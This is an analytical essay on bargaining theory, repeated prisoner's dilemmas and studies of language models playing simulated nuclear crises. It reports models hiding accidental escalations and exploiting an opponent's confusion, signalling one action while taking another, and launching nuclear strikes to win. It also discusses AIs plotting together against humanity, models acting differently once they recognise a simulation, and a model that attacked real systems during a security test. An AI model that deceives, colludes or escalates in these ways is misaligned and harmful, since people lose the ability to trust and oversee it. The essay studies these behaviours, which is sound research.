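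The simplified model in *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006) lets us calculate the loss from waiting. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and each is 1% likely to be a stubborn type that demands 60. Any settlement loses 5% of its value with each month of waiting. A rational side can concede and take 40 now, or wait another month and lose 5% of 40, or 2. If the other side concedes first, the side that waited gets 60 instead of 40, a gain of 20. A rational side is therefore willing to wait only if the other is at least 10% likely to concede in the next month.

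In equilibrium, each side concedes at exactly that rate. They take five months on average to settle, and a rational side can expect a settlement worth only 40 today, compared with 50 if they had split the 100 equally at once. The delay destroys a fifth of the value, even though there is a 98% chance that both sides are rational. If they fight while they wait, the result is a war of attrition. Any side still holding out after about 46 months must be stubborn. In one pair in 10,000, both sides are stubborn and they never settle.

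In this example, the loss stays at a fifth even if each side has only a one-in-a-million chance of being stubborn. This happens because the two sides are exactly alike. If B loses 6% a month by waiting instead of 5%, B concedes immediately 54% of the time when the chance of stubbornness is 1%, and 90% of the time when it is one in a million. Abreu and Gul find that delay generally disappears as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero. If there are many possible stubborn demands, the more patient side then gets the larger share.

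In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran this game in a laboratory and added some stubborn bargainers. Their subjects imitated the stubborn bargainers, as the theory predicts.

### Would a few irrational AIs ruin cooperation among the rest?

titotal claims that if 90% of AI systems were perfectly rational, the irrational 10% could still ruin cooperation by undermining trust. Whether this is true depends on the kind of agreement and on what the irrational systems do.

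The claim fails for many repeated dealings between two parties. Suppose 10% of AI systems always defect, the other 90% play tit-for-tat, and each pair meets for 20 rounds. A system that plays tit-for-tat gets 60 from a partner that does the same and 19 from a defector, for an average of 55.9. A system that always defects averages 23.6. Tit-for-tat would still do better even if only 3% of the other systems played it. If the irrational minority played tit-for-tat, it could even help rational systems cooperate, as in the model of Kreps and colleagues.

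The claim is much stronger for an agreement that any member can wreck. If ten AI systems plot together and each is 10% likely to be irrational in a way that exposes the plot, the chance that all ten are reliable is about 35%. With 20 systems, it is about 12%. titotal makes the claim about this kind of agreement, arguing that AIs would struggle to cooperate against humanity.

A minority can also ruin cooperation if a small risk of being attacked is enough to make the rational systems attack. In the earlier cascade example, the 10% of rivals that would attack no matter what led all the others to attack too.

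### Players that cannot count to the end

A limit on a player's memory can also make cooperation possible. Game theorists often model such a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's move, and the other player's move then determines the next state.

Suppose two automata play a prisoner's dilemma for exactly 100 rounds, and both use grim trigger. This strategy cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever, so it needs only two states. The only way to do better against it is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. Defecting in round 99 gives 5 and then 1, the same total as cooperating in the last two rounds, and defecting earlier is worse.

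An automaton needs 100 states to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect only in round 100. As long as the other side cooperates, an automaton that returns to an earlier state repeats what it did before, so it needs a separate state for each round. If neither side can have more than 99 states, neither can profit by switching strategy, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Perfect players with no limit on states would defect from the start.

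In 1985, Abraham Neyman used limits on the complexity of strategies to justify cooperation in games of known length. In 1986, Ariel Rubinstein let players prefer simpler machines for carrying out their strategies. If two grim-trigger machines never make mistakes, they never use the state that punishes defection, so each player would like to remove it. But the other player could then exploit the simpler machine.

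A computer can count to 100 with seven bits of memory, so this limit would hardly constrain an AI system. A more realistic reason for cooperation is that players may not know when the game will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. Grim trigger is dangerous if players make mistakes, since a single mistake ends cooperation permanently.

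### Language models in repeated dilemmas

In early tests, a leading language model behaved in this unforgiving way. Elif Akata and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), had GPT-4 play against an opponent that defected once and then always cooperated, and GPT-4 never cooperated again. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 tended to cooperate more than people do, but none of them combined the three traits of the most successful strategies, which avoid defecting first, retaliate against defection, and forgive.

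In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models played each other and simple strategies such as tit-for-tat. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each. After each phase, higher-scoring strategies gained copies and lower-scoring ones lost them. The models knew that each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round.

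When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, most matches lasted only a round or two. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated 96% of the time and died out. Their scores were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move respectively, but the rule for adding copies magnified small differences.

One tournament tested how the models coped with an unreliable opponent by repeatedly adding back a player that chose at random. The last tournament had only language models, a statistical algorithm and a random player. The table shows how often each model cooperated right after its opponent exploited it, in tournaments where matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round.

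| | Ordinary tournament | Random player added back | Mostly language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 11% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 23% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not tested | Not tested | 63% |

Both models in the first two tournaments forgave more when the random player kept returning, which makes sense if a defection is less likely to be deliberate. However, the safe level of forgiveness is below one-third when a match may end before a player can retaliate. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, it is about 26%. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini went well above this in the last tournament, so an opponent could have exploited them. Of the 20 places in the final population, Gemini and the statistical algorithm took six each, Claude took five and GPT-4o-mini took three.

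Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. All the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Including a random player also tests something different from a slip, because that player is always unreliable, whereas the feud between two tit-for-tat players begins with a single error by a reliable one.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) estimates how irregular newer models are by comparing each model's moves with the simple strategy they most resemble. The models departed from that strategy in 7% to 21% of rounds, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano near the top of that range. If those departures were all random errors, forgiveness would do much less to restore cooperation than it does when errors are rare. Two players who forgive one defection in three cooperate 97% of the time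 at an error rate of 1%, but 67% of the time at 20%.

A model that departs from a simple strategy may be following a more complicated one rather than making a mistake. Errors also make strategies harder to identify. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), two standard methods identified strategies with over 90% accuracy from error-free play, but did worse when 5% of moves were wrong.

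## What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to simulate crises by putting language models in charge of countries. The models choose among many options described in words, whereas a repeated prisoner's dilemma offers only two moves with known payoffs. The models often escalate, which is not necessarily an error, because a player without flaws would also escalate if that served its aims. For each result, we have to ask whether the model's choice came from false beliefs, randomness or too little reasoning, or from aims the researchers did not expect.

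### Early wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one model at a time played all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.

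In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had both language models and national-security experts play through a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models' choices. Most later studies have had no human players for comparison.

### A nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, describes a much longer contest in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army.

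Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over.

The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne numbered from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres). Returning all forces to their starting positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, and the first actual use of a nuclear weapon was 450. Threats to destroy cities were 850 and 950. The models saw only the descriptions, not the numbers.

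The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. A threat against cities counted in full only once either side had used a nuclear weapon. If both sides launched all-out nuclear attacks in the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction, but a side that launched alone could win. Both sides lost by fighting in most of the games discussed earlier, but here one side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so a player that cared only about winning often had good reason to escalate.

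The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of games. Both sides made nuclear signals, a milder step, in 95% of games too, and the title of the university's summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026), refers to that result. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that nuclear use made up at most 11% of any model's actions.

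No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of all actions. Payne finds the lack of concessions somewhat alarming, but under the rules, whichever side escalated more gained ground, so a model playing only to win had little reason to concede.

Payne also concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. Opponents de-escalated in the next turn after only 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats. After actual nuclear use, the figure was 14% or 18%, depending on which of his counts we use. To judge whether the threats worked, we would also need to know how often sides de-escalated without being threatened.

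### How deadlines reversed the results

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. The table shows wins and losses, leaving out the three games that models played against themselves.

| | Open-ended | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |
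| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, the median of its highest actions was 175, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward without using them. With a deadline, the median was 900. In the last turn of one game, it reasoned that it was behind and had "no future turn to recover", so it used a nuclear weapon and won.

If GPT-5.2 wanted only to win, its restraint in the open-ended games was a mistake, since it often recognised that it was losing. Payne suspects that RLHF gave it a preference for avoiding escalation, though he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. A player with that preference could behave this way without making any error. Suppose it values winning at 100 and using a nuclear weapon at −60, and that a nuclear strike would guarantee victory. While it still has a 50% chance of winning by conventional means, holding back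 is worth 50 and striking is worth 40, so it holds back. In the last turn it has no time left to recover, so holding back is worth 0 and it strikes.

The reversal is based on only 12 games. Randomly assigning GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses to its four open-ended and eight deadline games would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The change in how far the model escalated is stronger evidence than the change in its win rate.

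The deadlines also came with different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario. In one deadline scenario, the models read that their government would be destroyed if they lost and that "all options must be considered". In another, they read that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action" first.

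This second scenario gave the players reason to fear a surprise attack, as Schelling described. In one game, Gemini accepted the warning and launched an all-out attack by turn 4. In another, Claude noted that its intelligence had "significant gaps", began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won. Gemini's attack may have been a reasonable response to the information in the scenario, so it is weak evidence that Gemini would misjudge a real warning.

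### What the models expected of each other

Because each model made a forecast before acting, Payne could measure its misperceptions directly. The table gives the errors in points on his scale.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of error | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Average of actual action minus forecast | −6 | −55 | +43 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 51% | 59% |
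| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| Average error when the forecast was too low | 172 | 179 | 135 |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its opponents showed, which Payne compares with the wishful thinking that Jervis found in human leaders. Gemini tended to overestimate its opponents' aggression. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, but when it underestimated an opponent, it did so by more than GPT-5.2 did.

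The points are a rough measure. Most conventional actions are 10 points apart, while neighbouring nuclear actions can be 150 apart, so a one-step error counts for much more late in a crisis. The models also forecast different opponents. Claude had to predict GPT-5.2, which usually did what it signalled, while GPT-5.2 had to predict Gemini, which did so only half the time.

Some of the worst errors came just before a deadline. In turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast a nuclear test or similar display, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won outright. Claude had relied on its opponent's record and given too little weight to what a losing side might do with almost no turns left. Shallow reasoning seems to have led it to a false belief. In the finitely repeated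 prisoner's dilemma, too, cooperation in early rounds is a poor guide to behaviour in the last one.

Gemini made a similar error, although it had written that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike. Payne concludes that Gemini saw the danger but could not build it into its forecast. But the models had to name a single action. If Gemini assigned a 30% chance to a strike and 70% to a lesser threat, the lesser threat was the best forecast, even though it would be wrong three times in ten. Asking for the probability of each action would show whether Gemini had ignored the danger.

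Payne also suggests that credibility can speed up escalation, because two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible and finished their game in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond the mildest nuclear signal. The two pairs seem to have differed more in what they were willing to do than in whether they believed each other.

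### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne's simulation also introduced random accidents. When a side chose an action numbered 125 or above, the software could replace it with one that was one to three steps more escalatory. The chance was 5% if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, 10% if medium and 15% if high. The software told the affected side about the replacement but showed the opponent only the resulting action.

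Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on a total of 46 turns. The software notified each model of its own accidents and prompted it to consider disclosing them, but no model ever told its opponent that an action had been unintended. Some tried to benefit from the confusion. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now probably thought it was more reckless than it was, and planned to use that impression to secure its gains.

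Since no side offered an explanation, the tournament cannot show whether an opponent would have believed one. An opponent would have had some reason to doubt it, because a side that had escalated on purpose could have told the same story without sacrificing anything, which is Fearon's problem with cheap talk.

The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character instead of their circumstances.

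Whether it was an error depends on the opponent. Claude went beyond its signals in 60% of its most escalatory actions. Suppose a rival does this deliberately 60% of the time, and has an accident in 10% of the cases where it meant to keep to its signal. Out of 100 actions, 60 exceed the signal on purpose and four by accident, so any one of these 64 is only about 6% likely to be an accident. If the rival deliberately exceeded its signals only 5% of the time, the chance would be about two-thirds. An honest player would have more to gain from explaining an accident, because its opponent would have better reason to believe the explanation.

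Two accidents led to all-out nuclear war (1,000). GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) in one game and several limited nuclear strikes (725) in another, and the software raised both choices to 1,000. Both games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 could not explain. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game.

According to the critique, accidents only ever made actions more aggressive, and Payne counted the results as the models' own behaviour. The first table above, for example, shows GPT-5.2 reaching all-out war in 14% of its games, although it never chose to. Payne says clearly that these two cases were accidents, but he also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing to reach 1000". Some press reports went further. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrote that models chose actions beyond what their own reasoning supported in 86% of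 games, but that figure is the share of games in which the software caused an accident.

The accidents also affect the evidence on deception. In the final turn of the game that ended with limited strikes, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised its action to 1,000. Payne treats the gap between signal and action as evidence that GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it.

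Accidents may also have distorted the forecast errors. Suppose a model always forecasts its opponent's choice correctly, the opponent always chooses 175, and one action in ten has an accident. If rises of one, two and three steps are equally likely, an accident adds 175 points on average. The model would then seem to underestimate its opponent by an average of about 17 points if its forecasts were compared with the actions carried out instead of the actions chosen.

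Unlike the errors in quantal response models, Payne's accidents did not become rarer as the stakes rose, and they could only make an action more escalatory. We can learn from them how models respond to noise in another side's actions, but not how noisy the models' own choices are.

### Turning down the randomness

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) varied a model's randomness. They reran Rivera and colleagues' wargame with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, playing all eight countries. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

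They first lowered the model's temperature. In separate tests at the normal temperature, they added a short instruction to the prompt. The table shows the average score per country over ten runs of each version.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflect privately on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
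| Reflect privately on how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. The unchanged model took about six nuclear actions in its ten games, while the model that reflected on de-escalation took none.

The effect of temperature suggests that some of the escalation was noise. On this scale, a random slip can raise the score far more than lower it. If a country meant to choose an action that scored 0 but picked a nuclear one 1% of the time, its average would rise by 0.6. But about half the escalation remained when the model's choices were hardly random, and noise is unlikely to explain that half.

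The effect of the instructions is harder to interpret. They may have made the model reason further ahead, or signaled that its user wanted less escalation. Testing an instruction that asks for equally long reflection but doesn't mention risk would help separate these explanations. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so we also don't know whether the versions that escalated less played better.

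The researchers conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, though they chose it as a hard test because its developer had done little to train it against harmful answers.

### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured inconsistency on a much larger scale. The benchmark is a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some versions. Eight models answered each prompt five times.

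In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of a model's answers, and almost all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation may be harmless, since a player that sees two options as about equally good loses little by choosing between them at random. This explanation is less convincing for the 11% of prompts on which a model's answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

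The models differed in how random their answers looked. DeepSeek's five answers to a prompt all agreed for 25% of prompts, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it also gave non-nuclear ones. Gemini's answers all agreed for 72% of prompts, but it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. Asking the same model again would therefore catch more of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations than Gemini's.

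One run can easily miss a dangerous tendency. If a model recommends a nuclear option 20% of the time on some prompt, there is an 80% chance that it won't do so in a single run, and about a one in three chance that it won't do so in any of five runs. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in every run, so some of the disagreement between runs may come from the order, but they found only a small preference for particular positions in the escalation scenarios.

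The country in the prompt affected the share of nuclear options more than added pressure did. Averaged over the models, the share was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models.

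The differences between countries may be justified, since a good adviser would take each country's nuclear policy into account. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which models sometimes mentioned when advising it. The benchmark has no expert answers for comparison, so we can't use it to judge whether the models gave these policies the right weight.

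### When the language changes the decision

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed only the language of the prompt. In the scenario, two fictional countries compete for a resource, and only the one the model advises has nuclear weapons. It is the last round, a launch guarantees victory, and the other side cannot retaliate. The prompt mentions no civilians or moral concerns.

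In one version the model's side is losing badly, in another the two sides are level, and in the third the model's side will win whether or not it launches. Nine models faced each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often some of the models launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

| | Losing badly | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
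| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10%, 0% | 33%, 0% | 7%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

The other four models launched most of the time in every language. Switching from English did not always make a model more restrained. When Gemini Pro was already winning, it launched in 53% of English runs but in every French and Portuguese run.

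Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so their meaning may have differed slightly between languages. To check this, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When Sonnet was already winning, it launched 93% of the time if it reasoned in English and 37% if it reasoned in Japanese. Translation differences cannot explain this gap, because the prompt was in English in both cases. But adding the instruction to reason in English had raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so the wording of a prompt can matter as much as its language.

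Claude Sonnet often brought up morality unprompted, more often in Japanese than in English. In the English runs where it was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 with moral words and 11 of the 17 without. The moral reasoning may have caused the restraint, or something else may have caused both.

None of the flaws described so far fits this result well. The model doesn't need to predict its opponent, and the prompt states the consequences of launching. Random error would make its choices vary within each language, but would not explain such large differences between languages. Restraint isn't necessarily a mistake, either. A model that is already winning loses nothing in the game by not launching, and one that accepts defeat may care about the imaginary victims.

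Expected utility theory assumes that an agent ranks outcomes the same way however they are described. Claude Sonnet departs from perfect play because its ranking seems to depend on the language it reasons in. We therefore cannot describe its behaviour with a single set of payoffs.

### From a simulated crisis to a real one

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate, and that researchers should find out.

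The role a researcher assigns may be one source of a model's behavior. Payne described one of his two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Gemini, which he calls "The Madman", often wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a useful tool, but Claude did too when it played that leader. Payne replies that the models switched sides and kept their distinctive styles. This is good evidence that they differ in how they play a role, but not that they would behave the same way without one.

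The models may also behave differently because they recognize that the crisis is simulated. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates may therefore overstate how often these models would recommend a launch if they believed the crisis was real. But a model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real systems during a security test.

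Tong Zhao of Princeton University, whom Jacobs quotes, suggests that AI models may not understand stakes as people do. This would be a more basic failure than misjudging an opponent. But when a simulation penalises only lost territory, a model may use nuclear weapons because it understands the scoring, so their use doesn't show that it has failed to understand the stakes.

Newer models have replaced those in Payne's tournament, as he expected, so the exact rates are already of limited use. Even for a single model, the rates depend heavily on the setting. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games against Claude, Gemini and itself, and in all of its games with a deadline. It launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game, including versions where it was already winning, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the escalation questions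 of Jensen and colleagues. A forecaster could therefore use these results to justify very different estimates of GPT-5.2's probability of attacking in a model of war.
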